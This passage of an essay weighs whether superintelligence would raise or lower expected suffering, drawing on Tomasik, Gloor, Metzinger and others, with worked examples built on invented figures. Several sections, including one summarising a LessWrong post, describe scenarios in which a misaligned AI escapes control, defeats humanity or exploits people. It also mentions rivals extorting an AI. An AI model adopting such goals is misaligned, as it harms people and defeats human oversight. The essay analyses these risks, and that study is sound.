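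Sotala and Gloor warn that giving an AI the fallback goal of reducing suffering would invite extortion if there were several superintelligences, even though reducing suffering is the purpose of the fallback. Even with no rivals, a fallback AI that cared only about suffering would have a reason to end all life, because that would end all suffering.

Another proposed fallback is to give an AI the objective of buying time while people solve alignment more carefully. Rivals would gain nothing by threatening such an AI with suffering, but it might also do nothing about suffering that already existed. The fallback would therefore be safest if people used the extra time quickly.

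## Does superintelligence raise or lower expected suffering overall?

A superintelligence could protect digital workers and relieve animals' pain, or it could torment both because of an error in its goal. Whether superintelligence raises or lowers expected suffering depends on how likely each outcome is and how much suffering it would contain.

### Adding up the outcomes

For each possible outcome of building superintelligence, take the difference between the suffering in that outcome and the suffering in the comparison case, the future that would have happened otherwise. Multiply each difference by the chance of the outcome, then add up the results:

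p₁ × (S₁ − C) + p₂ × (S₂ − C) + …

Here p₁ is the chance of the first outcome, S₁ is the suffering in it, and C is the suffering in the comparison case, or the average suffering if that case is uncertain. A positive total means superintelligence raises expected suffering.

The figures in this table are invented, with C set at 10 units.

| Outcome | Chance | Suffering | Difference from 10 | Chance × difference |
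|---|---|---|---|---|
| **An aligned AI prevents most suffering** | 90% | 2 | −8 | −7.2 |
| **An indifferent AI runs painful experiments** | 9% | 20 | +10 | +0.9 |
| **An AI with a reversed goal creates victims** | 1% | 1,010 | +1,000 | +10.0 |
| **Total** | 100% | | | **+3.7** |

In this example, superintelligence reduces suffering in nine cases out of ten but raises expected suffering by 3.7 units. If the chance of a reversed goal were 0.5 per cent and the chance of an aligned AI 90.5 per cent, superintelligence would instead lower expected suffering by about 1.3 units. A change of half a percentage point in the chance of a reversed goal is therefore enough to reverse the answer, and nobody can estimate that chance nearly so precisely.

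An AI can remove at most the 10 units of suffering that would have existed anyway, but there is no such limit on how much it can add, so unlikely disasters can dominate the sum. Tomasik's one-in-a-million threshold for reversed goals arises for the same reason. An AI could prevent more suffering if the comparison case were worse. If C were 50 instead of 10, perhaps because several ruthless AIs would otherwise compete, the total for the original table would be −36.3.

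Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent can therefore estimate very different expected losses if they disagree about how much would be lost.

Not everyone accepts averages as a guide to action. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues for a decision theory that gives extra weight to the worst cases. He concludes that such theories sometimes recommend hastening human extinction, even for people who value future happiness, and he expects many readers to reject that result. In our example, someone who gave the worst case extra weight by counting the 0.5 per cent chance of a reversed goal as 1 per cent would be back at +3.7. Others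 think we should ignore tiny chances, since otherwise anyone could condemn any plan by imagining a large enough disaster, though it's hard to call 1 per cent tiny.

### Tomasik's made-up numbers

Tomasik has tried to estimate part of this sum by comparing a typical uncontrolled AI with a "human-inspired" one, whose goals come from human values. He calls his figures "made-up estimates". They are in arbitrary units, with suffering negative and prevented suffering positive.

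| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Suffering subroutines, including worker robots** | −20 | −30 |
| **Experiments and scientific simulations** | −80 | −60 |
| **Behaviour that people would consider crazy or extreme** | −10 | – |
| **Wild animals that environmentalists insist on preserving** | – | −0.2 |
| **Environmentalists' simulations of nature** | – | −3 |
| **Simulations people value for their own sake** | – | −100 |
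| **Sadists with access to computing power** | – | −15 |
| **Ways of making the universe larger or longer-lasting** | −100 | −70 |
| **Ways to reduce suffering that nobody has yet imagined** | – | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Tomasik expects the human-inspired AI to cause slightly more suffering, even though he also expects it to have more empathy. He thinks empathy would make experiments less cruel, as it has for some laboratory animals. It might also lead to kinder designs for worker robots, but human goals could require more of these robots, because a simulated person enjoying life needs computing power the whole time, while a paperclip needs no further work once it exists.

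Simulations that people value make the largest difference. Tomasik doesn't expect most of them to contain intense suffering, but he gives them −100 because people might run so many that even a small share of horrible ones would add up to a lot of suffering. If he gave them −50 instead, the human-inspired total would be −178.2, and the ranking would reverse.

Other changes have equally large effects. Nearly half of the uncontrolled AI's total comes from the possibility that it could make the universe bigger or last longer, which physics may not allow. Without that row, the totals are −110 for the uncontrolled AI and −158.2 for the controlled one. An uncontrolled AI might also have the goal of reducing something, such as cancer, which would favor a smaller universe. Tomasik suggests about +50 for that row then, which would bring the AI's total to −60.

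The table also leaves out near misses, which Tomasik discusses but does not quantify. He says his analysis has "huge error bars" and that considerations he left out may outweigh those he included, so a gap of 18.2 units is no reason to prefer an uncontrolled AI. The numbers are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Judging by them, someone who wants less suffering should worry a great deal about what people will choose to simulate.

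In these estimates, the amount of suffering also depends on whose values the AI has. Suppose its makers insisted that it stop sadists and keep nearly all suffering out of entertainment, so that those two entries became 0 and −10. The human-inspired total would then be −123.2, far better than the uncontrolled AI's −210. The makers could do this while keeping ordinary human values, since most people already say they would take suffering seriously in both cases.

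Both totals are negative, so on these figures either AI is worse than an empty universe. The table ranks two kinds of superintelligence but doesn't include a future in which people never build any.

### More likely than not to increase suffering?

Tomasik separately estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. He counts only suffering, not any happiness the settlers create. He gives a chance of about 30 per cent that technological development prevents more suffering than it causes.

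He reaches these figures by looking for ways settlement might reduce suffering and finding that most have a counterpart that would increase suffering at least as much. For example, settlement might allow alien animals to be rescued, but it might also spread animals from Earth. He also thinks something totally unexpected could matter more than any of these.

Even if Tomasik is right that settlement has a 70 per cent chance of increasing suffering, it could still reduce expected suffering, which also depends on how much each outcome would add or prevent. If settlement has a 70 per cent chance of adding 1 unit of suffering and a 30 per cent chance of preventing 10, it prevents 2.3 units on average. If the amounts are swapped, it adds 6.7 units on average.

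### Why others are more hopeful

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that preventing human extinction makes the future better in expectation. Their subject is wider than AI, but it overlaps with the dispute about superintelligence because nearly all future beings would probably live after space is settled, and their welfare would depend mostly on what the most powerful agents wanted.

One paper first considers a future in which today's world simply spreads to other planets, and it leaves open whether that would be good. In its model, the result is positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a person's neurons counts as a ten-thousandth of a person under the first method and as a hundredth under the second. The second method gives small wild animals so much more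 weight that their suffering outweighs people's happiness.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about motives. They compare what future agents will want for others with what we would want after long reflection. The two are fairly likely to agree if our descendants also reflect carefully, and likely to be unrelated if we lose control. They should rarely be exact opposites, because very few of the things an agent could want are the reverse of what we want, and because more people are kind than sadistic. So if future agents can get what they want, they should deliberately create far more happiness than misery.

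They recognise that agents with unrelated goals could still cause terrible side effects, for example by using sentient robots as tools. But they expect deliberate effort to have more effect per unit of resources. A robot's designer wants it to work well, and its feelings are incidental, whereas a mind designed purely for bliss can produce far more happiness from the same energy.

Suppose future agents use 100 units of resources on robots without regard for their welfare, which produces 100 units of suffering. They also use 1 unit on minds designed for bliss, which produces 1,000 units of happiness, and sadists use a fortieth of a unit on minds designed for agony, which produces 25 units of suffering. With these invented numbers, happiness exceeds suffering by 875 units, even though about 99% of the resources go to the robots.

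But this future still contains 125 units of suffering, and the blissful minds don't reduce it. The argument gives a good reason to expect more happiness than suffering, but not to expect less suffering. Kind agents would reduce expected suffering only if they also redesigned the robots or stopped the sadists. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that settling an otherwise empty universe looks bad to anyone who cares much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness.

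They give such people other reasons to want humanity to survive, besides relieving suffering elsewhere and settling space before aliens do. Work against extinction tends to encourage cooperation between countries and helps prevent smaller catastrophes whose survivors might develop AI in a desperate arms race or with worse values. They also think that preventing a misaligned AI from causing extinction is probably good, even from the most sceptical position they consider, because such an AI would probably settle space itself.

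Tomasik's table gives some reason to doubt this last step, because in it a human-inspired AI causes slightly more suffering than an uncontrolled one. DiGiovanni, who wrote a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, also thinks, very tentatively, that an uncontrolled AI might cause slightly less suffering than people would. Neither view rests on much evidence. The disagreement is about whether human empathy would prevent more suffering than our desire to create complex, feeling minds would add.

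### How far can we rely on kindness?

DiGiovanni accepts that future people will probably know more and reason better than we do, but he doubts that they will therefore cause little suffering. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to steadily reduce the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to expand enormously. Digital minds may seem even stranger to us than farmed animals do, which could make them easier to neglect.

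He also points out that people can increase suffering while trying to do good. A civilization that regards new life as a gift might fill galaxies with it, and some of those lives would be terrible. He thinks any long-lived civilization is likely to be strongly attached to existence, since groups without that attachment would tend to die out. More reflection might not remove it.

One rough estimate of whether our descendants would relieve more suffering in space than they created depends on how much they would spend on altruistic aims relative to cruel ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed a ratio of 40 to 1. DiGiovanni thinks 10 to 1 is the most anyone could justify, and with that ratio the estimate is that our descendants would create more suffering than they relieved. Neither ratio is based on measurement. The estimate also depends on whether "altruistic" includes well-meant projects that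 add suffering, which may matter more than the number of sadists.

DiGiovanni grants that helping wild animals is one of the strongest reasons for people who prioritise suffering to want humanity to survive, since nobody else on Earth could do it. But he thinks the possible harm from spreading wildlife into space is much larger. Even a one-in-a-million chance of spreading it to a million planets like Earth would, on average, add one Earth's worth of wild animals. That calculation is correct, but people who distrust tiny probabilities would refuse to act on it. A superintelligence that cared about animals could also remove most of this risk by keeping wildlife out of space.

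### Are pleasure and pain equally cheap to make?

If someone designed minds purely to feel, the balance of happiness and suffering would depend on how much of each the same energy could produce. Shulman's 2012 argument about civilizations that prefer pleasure relies on the amounts being equal. According to Knutsson's reply, Shulman compares hardware built to produce the most pleasure per joule with hardware built to produce the most pain per joule, and by symmetry expects the same number of units from each.

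This matters to optimists because our own experience suggests otherwise. Many people would refuse a day of the best pleasure they can imagine if it came with a day of the worst pain. Evolution may explain this, since an animal can lose everything through a single injury but rarely gains as much from a single meal. An engineer designing a digital mind would not have to copy that imbalance.

Suppose future agents use 6 joules on pleasure for every 4 on pain. If each joule produces 1 unit of either, pleasure exceeds pain by 2 units. If pain is twice as efficient, there are 8 units of pain and only 6 of pleasure. Shulman's conclusion that a slight preference for pleasure would be enough for pleasure to exceed pain therefore depends on equal efficiency.

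Knutsson mainly objects that nobody has defined the unit. He compares the question with asking whether fear or pride takes more energy to produce. We could invent a "fearon" and a "pridon", but until someone explained how much fear makes one fearon, the question would have no answer. Some philosophers define a unit of feeling as the smallest difference a person can notice. That might work roughly in an experiment on people, but it's unclear what it would mean for a fish, let alone a machine nobody has built. A machine could also go through a huge number of barely noticeable changes without suffering severely.

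He adds that the totals of pleasure and pain per joule could be equal even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure, because the hardware that produced the most pleasure might do it with a huge number of mild pleasures. Pain machines might also be easier to design and build, which would matter even if both kinds of machine used energy equally well once running.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions the symmetry more fundamentally, using a view like Knutsson's that no experience is better than neutral. If that view is right, pain has no positive counterpart.

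Knutsson's point about units seems right, and it counts equally against claims to know that pain is more efficient than pleasure. Without an agreed unit, symmetry is at best a starting assumption, and the arguments against it have no better measurements behind them than the arguments for it.

DiGiovanni gives a different reason to think bad outcomes are easier to produce. Many people believe that a really good life needs several things at once, including pleasure, friendship, freedom, variety and contact with reality, whereas agony needs only pain. If a really good life needs ten ingredients and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being present, all ten occur together only about 11 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to expect more misery than really good lives from processes that aim at neither. The argument is less convincing for a superintelligence that aimed at good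 lives, because such a system could supply all ten ingredients together.

### Could our descendants decide later?

We may not need to know now whether the future will contain more suffering or less. If humanity survives, wiser people could study the question later and decide not to settle space if they found it would be harmful. Extinction would remove that choice. This "option value" is a common reason to want humanity to survive despite doubts about its future.

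Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option to decide later against settling space is worth fairly little. To use it, future people would have to understand the problem, care about it, and be able to stop everyone else from settling space. People like that would probably settle space fairly humanely anyway. An indifferent or malicious AI would cause much more suffering and would not choose to stop. In their model, the value of the future is most likely between −0.9 and +0.9, and the option adds only 0.07.

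This example uses three equally likely futures with invented values. In the first, thoughtful people settle space and create a value of +10. In the second, thoughtful people settle space but cause a net loss, for a value of −2. In the third, an uncontrolled AI settles space, for a value of −20. The average is −4. If the people in the second future can foresee the loss and stay home, that future's value rises to 0 and the average rises to about −3.3, but the third future's value is still −20.

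Tomasik is even more doubtful. He expects that if people discovered an enormous new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. He thinks people usually want to spread life, so those who want to prevent suffering shouldn't assume later generations will agree with them.

Option value is a stronger reason to delay superintelligence than to trust it. People who wait a decade can still build it afterwards, but if they build a singleton now, they may never be able to undo it. Waiting helps only if they use the time to learn something and nobody more reckless builds superintelligence first.

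### Between paradise and extinction

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that the future has more possible outcomes than the two that people often assume when discussing AI, a wonderful civilization or nothing of value. An immortal world dictator, for example, could create almost any society, from the best possible to the worst, depending on what the dictator wanted. Nothing would guarantee that the dictator would discover what is good, or care about it.

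Forethought divides the effect of an action into the change in the chance of an existential catastrophe and the change in how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Its example is a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero but makes every later period 5 per cent worse. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the government gains 1 through survival and loses 5 through lower quality, a net loss of 4.

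Aligned superintelligence could affect expected suffering by changing both the chance that civilization survives and the amount of suffering a surviving civilization causes. Suppose a surviving civilization would cause 10 units of suffering and an extinct one none. If aligned superintelligence raised the chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent, expected suffering would rise from 8 units to 9. If it also reduced the suffering in a surviving civilization from 10 units to 8, expected suffering would fall to 7.2, which is below the original level even though survival is more likely. If it reduced that suffering only to 9 units, expected suffering would be 8.1, slightly above the original level.

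These figures assume that extinction leaves nobody to suffer. If an uncontrolled AI killed everyone and then caused 15 units of suffering itself, raising the chance of survival would reduce suffering even if people's lives didn't improve.

Forethought expects several decisions this century to have effects that could last indefinitely, including who controls advanced AI, what rights digital beings have, and who gets resources in space. If so, the quality of futures in which humanity survives isn't fixed, and an estimate made today could change a great deal as people make those decisions. Forethought discusses value in general and doesn't separately estimate the probability of astronomical suffering.

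### One future, several verdicts

People who agree on how much suffering a future would contain can still disagree about whether that future is worth having. One example, from Althaus and Gloor (2016), is a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. The table compares that future with an empty universe, assuming that all happy lives are equally good and all unhappy lives equally bad.

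| How someone weighs the lives | Verdict |
|---|---|
| **One happy life makes up for one unhappy life** | Far better than an empty universe |
| **It takes a million happy lives to make up for one unhappy life** | Still far better |
| **It takes a trillion happy lives to make up for one unhappy life** | Worse |
| **No number of happy lives can make up for an unhappy one** | Worse |
| **All happiness together can never be worth more than 10^20 happy lives** | Worse |

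With ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, the verdict depends on whether it takes more or fewer than ten billion happy beings to outweigh one unhappy being. Few people have a settled opinion about that.

The last row doesn't require giving suffering special priority. Forethought discusses views on which value has an upper limit. These views appeal to many people because a world of a hundred billion free and happy people already seems about as good as a world could be. Someone who thinks that happiness has such a limit, but that every extra victim is as bad as the last, could judge this enormous and mostly happy civilization a disaster. They could judge it differently if the limit also applied to suffering, or to the balance of happiness and suffering.

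DiGiovanni defends the stricter views with the very repugnant conclusion. In a simple example, one world has 10 people with superb lives, each worth 100, for a total of 1,000. A second world has 100 people in agony, each at −100, and 12,000 people whose lives are barely worth living, each at +1, for a total of −10,000 + 12,000 = 2,000. Under classical utilitarianism, the second world is better. Many people find that unacceptable, but the stricter views also have an implication that is hard to accept, which is that a paradise of any size could not make up for one person's agony.

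On all these views, the future in the table contains 10^25 more unhappy beings than an empty universe. If the alternative were an uncontrolled AI that would create 10^26 unhappy beings, the same future would prevent nine-tenths of the suffering, and it would be better on every view in the table as long as the AI created no happiness to offset the suffering it caused.

The estimate of suffering itself also depends on moral judgements, such as how much a shrimp's pain counts compared with a person's, and whether a million mild headaches can add up to more suffering than one case of torture. Two researchers with identical predictions could therefore report different totals.

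### Surveys and forecasts

There is no good estimate of expected suffering under superintelligence. No expert survey appears to include a question about how likely an s-risk is, though several include related questions.

Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) comes closest to answering this question. In early 2025 they surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked what the overall welfare of all digital minds would be ten years after the first one, assuming that machine learning produced that first mind by 2040. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral, the median answer was 5 and the average 4.4. Of the 52 who answered, 20 per cent expected the overall balance to be negative.

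The hopeful respondents thought that designers might make digital minds happy on purpose, that contented digital workers might be more productive, and that the minds might be able to change themselves. The pessimists expected owners to treat digital minds as tools and thought that training might hurt them. Respondents also expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. Their median estimate was that, within five years of the first one, digital minds would together have the same capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

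This is mild evidence that informed people lean towards optimism about early digital minds. But the question was about happiness minus suffering, so a respondent could answer 5 and still expect a great deal of suffering. If there were digital minds equivalent to a billion people and a tenth of them were miserable, that would amount to 100 million miserable people, however happy the rest were. Ten years is also a short time compared with the settlement of space. Caviola and Saad warn, too, that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds important.

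Other surveys cover different disasters. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports answers from 59 people who attended a conference on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The question combined outcomes that could involve vastly different amounts of suffering. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent and noted that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Commenters also objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared similar views.

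In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would cause a major disaster before the end of 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, put it at 70 per cent. A disaster counted as major if it killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion of damage. Neither figure can be used as the probability of an s-risk, because a disaster could meet these thresholds while causing far less than astronomical suffering.

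Arguments about how bad the future might be can't replace forecasts either. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* suggests that extinction could be the lesser evil once people take the possible horrors seriously. But its authors wrote it for a contest to find objections, chose their side before they began, and had little background in the subject. The report can raise neglected possibilities, but the side it takes is no evidence of which side has the better case.

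A direct survey would be worth doing, though its answers would be hard to interpret. Respondents would need to know whether to compare superintelligence with a lasting ban, an uncontrolled AI or several competing AIs. They would also have to say which minds they thought could suffer. Someone certain that computers can't feel anything would give suffering subroutines a probability of zero, and might then worry most about animals on other planets.

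## What should people who give priority to suffering do about AI?

People who give priority to preventing suffering have to act without a reliable estimate of whether superintelligence would increase or reduce it. They also face several decisions that are easy to confuse. One is whether to oppose building superintelligence, and another is whether to support alignment work if somebody will build it anyway. They can ask for extra safeguards whatever they decide on those two questions.

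Someone who thinks that a world without superintelligence would contain the least suffering, and a world under an uncontrolled one the most, could consistently campaign against building it and fund alignment research in case the campaign fails. The first decision compares building superintelligence with not building it, while the second compares an aligned superintelligence with an uncontrolled one.

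### A ban until 2050

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) proposed a global ban until 2050 on research intended to create artificial consciousness or known to risk creating it. He fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a huge increase in the number of minds having experiences they would avoid if they could. He thinks evolution caused one such explosion when it produced animals with complex nervous systems, and that we should not start another in machines.

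He argues that nobody can calculate the risk, because we have no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that would apply to any kind of hardware. Since the harm could be enormous and irreversible, he considers it unethical to take the chance. He would combine the ban with a duty to fund research on artificial suffering, and the results could end the ban early or extend it beyond 2050.

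Metzinger begins that research by proposing four conditions that any system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself so that it experiences pain as its own, and be capable of states that it wants to avoid. It must also experience those states as simply real, without recognising them as products of its own processing. If he is right, reliably blocking any one of these conditions would prevent a machine from suffering. He suggests a conscious system that identifies only with awareness itself and has no sense of being a particular body or agent, and he cites evidence that people sometimes have experiences like this.

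He admits that this research could produce the first machine that suffers. He also cites a warning from Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, that malevolent people could use a better understanding of suffering to cause more of it.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument makes a category error, meaning that it applies a concept to something the concept cannot apply to. This objection would have to be almost certainly correct to remove the case for a ban, because Metzinger's argument requires only a real possibility that machines could suffer.

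The wording of the ban is a bigger problem. It covers consciousness but not intelligence, so a company could keep making its systems more capable as long as it did not "knowingly" risk making them conscious. Experts disagree about whether current systems are already conscious. Read strictly, the ban would stop most work on advanced AI, because any developer who has heard of that disagreement is knowingly taking the risk. But if the ban were read leniently, a company could continue by declaring consciousness unlikely.

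It is also unclear who would enforce the ban. From 2018 to 2020 Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics. He reports that the group removed artificial suffering and superintelligence from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought discussing long-term risks would hurt their marketing. He concludes that political institutions can't yet handle such problems and that researchers must take most of the responsibility.

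### More suffering than everyone alive

Beckers (2017), in *AAAI*, argues that humanity should not try to create a highly intelligent, conscious AI. He says a being "supersuffers" if it suffers more than everyone alive today put together. An AI might supersuffer by accident because it would think so fast. Its makers might test its reactions to a million injuries in a fraction of a second, and a programming mistake might set its sensitivity to pain a thousand times too high. Humanity could certainly avoid this by not building AI, so Beckers thinks we would be responsible if it happened.

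One could object that the same AI might instead feel pleasure on that scale. Beckers replies by imagining a button that is equally likely to break a random person's leg or heal somebody's broken leg. Almost everyone would think it wrong to press the button, which suggests that causing harm deserves more blame than causing an equal benefit deserves praise. A strict utilitarian could reject this, as Beckers accepts, but most people who give priority to suffering would not.

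Beckers's argument that supersuffering is likely enough to matter is weaker than his argument that it is possible. He defines supersuffering as more suffering than that of about 8 billion people. If its probability is one in a thousand, the expected harm is comparable to the suffering of 8 million people. If it is one in 10 billion, the expected harm is comparable to less than one person's. Beckers says nobody has the evidence to justify such a low figure, but the same is true of the higher one. He also leaves animals out, weighing the harm only against benefits to humans and pleasure for the AI. For someone who cares about all suffering, the largest benefit might be what an AI could do for animals.

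Beckers concludes that anyone who accepts his argument may have a duty to stay in AI research and make supersuffering less likely, because if ethically careful researchers leave, less careful ones will build AI anyway. This assumes that a researcher's departure doesn't affect whether humanity succeeds in building AI. The assumption is plausible for one junior employee but not for a large group of the best researchers, and people who already work in AI have a personal motive to believe it.

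### Fight or bargain?

Tomasik thinks that space settlement will probably increase suffering, yet he advises people who agree with him not to fight it. He expects others to develop the technology anyway, and he expects those who most wanted AI and space travel to eventually hold most of the world's power. He recommends offering them a deal in which they may spread into space if they take more care to prevent suffering there, for instance by not spreading wildlife or running cruel simulations.

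Suppose that settlers would cause 100 units of suffering. A campaign with a 1 per cent chance of stopping them would prevent 1 unit on average, while a deal with a 30 per cent chance of persuading them to cut the suffering by a fifth would prevent 6. The deal is also safer if its supporters are wrong and technological development prevents more suffering than it causes. Tomasik puts the chance of this at about 30 per cent. In that case, successful opponents would have stopped something good, while people who had made a deal would still benefit.

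Opposition also uses up money that both sides could spend better. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of one group lobbying governments against space exploration while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted their donations. Tomasik suggests that such groups agree to give the opposing funds to a project they both value instead.

Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the best strategies never cheated first. Tomasik concludes that people worried about suffering should begin by cooperating, though they may temporarily stop if the other side ignores them.

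Tomasik also worries about reputation. People sometimes compare opponents of technology to the Unabomber, and a few violent activists have damaged the image of animal advocacy. Nearly everyone wants to prevent suffering, but he fears that an aggressive campaign against humanity's future could turn people against that goal.

To strike a bargain, however, suffering reducers need something to offer. If opposition really is almost hopeless, technologists lose little by ignoring it and have no reason to make concessions to end it. Suffering reducers would then rely mainly on goodwill and on requests that others could easily grant. That may be enough to secure a rule against torture, but probably not to keep most galaxies empty. A deal made today would also have to bind people, or AIs, who had no part in making it.

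### Does alignment work help?

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor (2018) considers moral views that in practice recommend making bad futures less likely over making wonderful ones more likely. He concludes that people with these views should not prioritize preventing human extinction in general, but that AI alignment is probably good by their values.

Gloor treats nuclear war and engineered pandemics differently from uncontrolled superintelligence because of what would happen afterwards. He thinks there is roughly an 80 to 93 per cent chance that a nuclear war or engineered pandemic would only delay space settlement, because survivors would eventually rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make settlement perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more likely. On a downside-focused view this is mainly a harm, but a rebuilt civilization might also have worse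 politics and crueller values. Gloor tentatively thinks the harm from making settlement more likely outweighs that risk. But an uncontrolled superintelligence that killed everyone would probably settle space itself, so preventing that disaster would affect who settles space more than whether anyone does.

A superintelligence with compassionate goals would accept cruder simulations or slightly less efficient robots to avoid suffering. Gloor weighed this against the danger of a near miss and the possibility that rivals would threaten an aligned AI with things that humans hate. He judged alignment work to be "roughly neutral or slightly positive" when researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive when they try hard to avoid them.

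Even so, he says that people with downside-focused views should not increase the risk of extinction, because most others care deeply about survival and there are more cooperative ways to reduce suffering. He adds that someone can give high priority to suffering and still value humanity's survival, if morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as concern for their welfare.

On a suffering-focused view, one drawback of alignment work is that keeping people alive and in charge preserves futures in which they create vast numbers of minds, some of them miserable. An AI that killed everyone and had no use for minds might cause far less suffering than our descendants would. Even research aimed only at preventing the worst outcomes could have the same drawback if it also made AI less likely to kill us.

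But completely indifferent AI may not be a realistic alternative. Companies want their systems to do what people ask, so they will try to give them goals related to human wishes even if every researcher worried about the long-term future resigns. The choice would then be between a clumsy attempt at alignment and a careful one, and the risk of a near miss is a reason to prefer the careful one. This argument has some force, but it assumes that better research would get AI past the stage where its goals are close to human values but wrong in ways that could cause great suffering. The research might instead only bring AI closer to that stage.

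Gloor has since written that it is hard to tell whether additional alignment work raises or lowers the risk of astronomical suffering. He thinks the effect is probably small either way, because companies will attempt alignment regardless and its connection to suffering is indirect. Measures aimed directly at the worst outcomes should have a larger effect. He therefore suggests judging the work people fund as a whole, which could include ordinary alignment research as long as it also includes enough of these measures to lower the risk overall.

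Tomasik is similarly undecided about human control. Vinding (2024) reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik gives a 52 per cent probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. However, Tomasik's made-up totals for the two cases slightly favour uncontrolled AI.

### Would delay reduce suffering?

Most supporters of a pause want time for safety research to catch up, so that humanity can keep control of AI. Vinding objects that they often treat human control as good and loss of control as bad, when people in control could also cause suffering on a vast scale. He thinks it is about equally urgent to prevent horrific futures where humans keep control and those where they lose it. He isn't against campaigning for a pause, but he doubts any realistic version would clearly help, and thinks people who want to reduce suffering have better options.

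One answer to Vinding is that an uncontrolled superintelligence could do far more harm than humanity because it would be much more powerful. This is true if the alternative is a world without superintelligence, but not if the alternative is a superintelligence that people control, because they could use its power as they liked.

A pause could also backfire by giving more groups time to catch up, so that several rivals would be ready to build superintelligence when the pause ended. A global ban that also stopped those groups would avoid this but would be much harder to achieve.

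A utilitarian could argue for delaying AI on the grounds of suffering instead of survival. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual case depends on moral assumptions that are not strictly utilitarian, but grants that a utilitarian could favour delay because a misaligned AI might cause immense suffering. That argument requires reasons to think that people who used the extra time to keep control would cause less suffering than a misaligned AI, which Vinding doubts.

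*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a March 2026 LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives another reason for delay. It assumes that an AI escapes control and eventually defeats humanity. A very capable AI might kill everyone within days, while a weaker one would have to fight a long war and might keep people alive because it needed them. The post compares this to farming, where people use animals for meat and leather because they cannot yet make good enough substitutes cheaply. An AI trained on human preferences might end up with a distorted interest in people, and it would use real people if it couldn't build substitutes.

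According to the post, the worst AI is one strong enough to win but still dependent on humans, so if alignment is going to fail, it is better for it to fail with a more capable AI.

This supports keeping control for longer as AI improves, but not simply halting progress, because a halt in the dangerous middle range would leave AI there until work resumed. According to the post, passing through that range faster would reduce suffering.

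It also recognises that a weaker AI is more likely to fail, and that a failed rebellion could frighten people into taking precautions. Suppose a weak AI would cause 10 units of suffering if it won, and a strong one would cause 4. If the strong AI is certain to win, the weak one is worse on average only if its chance of winning is above 40 per cent. Any precautions taken after a failed rebellion would raise that threshold.

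The argument matters less for astronomical suffering than for the fate of people alive at the time. A ten-year war that made 8 billion people miserable throughout would cause 80 billion years of suffering. A trillion robots could suffer more than that in a month. A weak AI that won would presumably become strong, and might then treat its robots as badly as an AI that was strong from the start. The post also concedes that the substitutes for people built by a strong AI might be able to suffer too.

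### Is AI the right thing to work on?

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* (2026) considers whether people should concentrate on AI. The main reason to do so is the risk of lock-in, in which a state, a company or an AI uses its power to make harmful values permanent. There may be limited time to prevent this. The essay also cites measurements by the evaluation group METR that show rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

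The case against focusing on AI is partly that AI may spread slowly, as electricity did, and that today's methods may not lead to superintelligence. The growth METR has measured makes slow progress harder to count on, but the other doubts in the essay don't depend on slow progress. Powerful companies and governments may ignore a small group of altruists, AI already gets a lot of attention, and nobody knows which policies would reduce suffering. A faster transition might make these problems worse, since it would leave less time to learn which policies would help.

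The essay recommends taking AI seriously without focusing on it exclusively. It favours building a community of people who work on the subject and funding neglected research, such as work on artificial suffering and cooperation between AIs. This is sensible advice for a movement, but someone choosing a career will still have to decide whether to work on AI.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* (2026) proposes a field in which some of that community could study how laws, institutions and social norms around AI could reduce suffering as effectively as possible. Researchers would rank problems by how much suffering is at stake, how solvable they are and how little attention they get. They would also study whether small changes to policies that governments already want for other reasons, such as national security, would make those policies better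 at reducing suffering.

Stewart, in *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, proposes amending the European Union's AI Act to make protecting animals a core value, add risks to animals to the assessments it requires, and ban AI systems that directly inflict suffering on them. The EU's treaties already recognise animals as sentient beings. He knows of only one set of national AI guidelines that expresses concern for animals' well-being, which Serbia issued in 2023.

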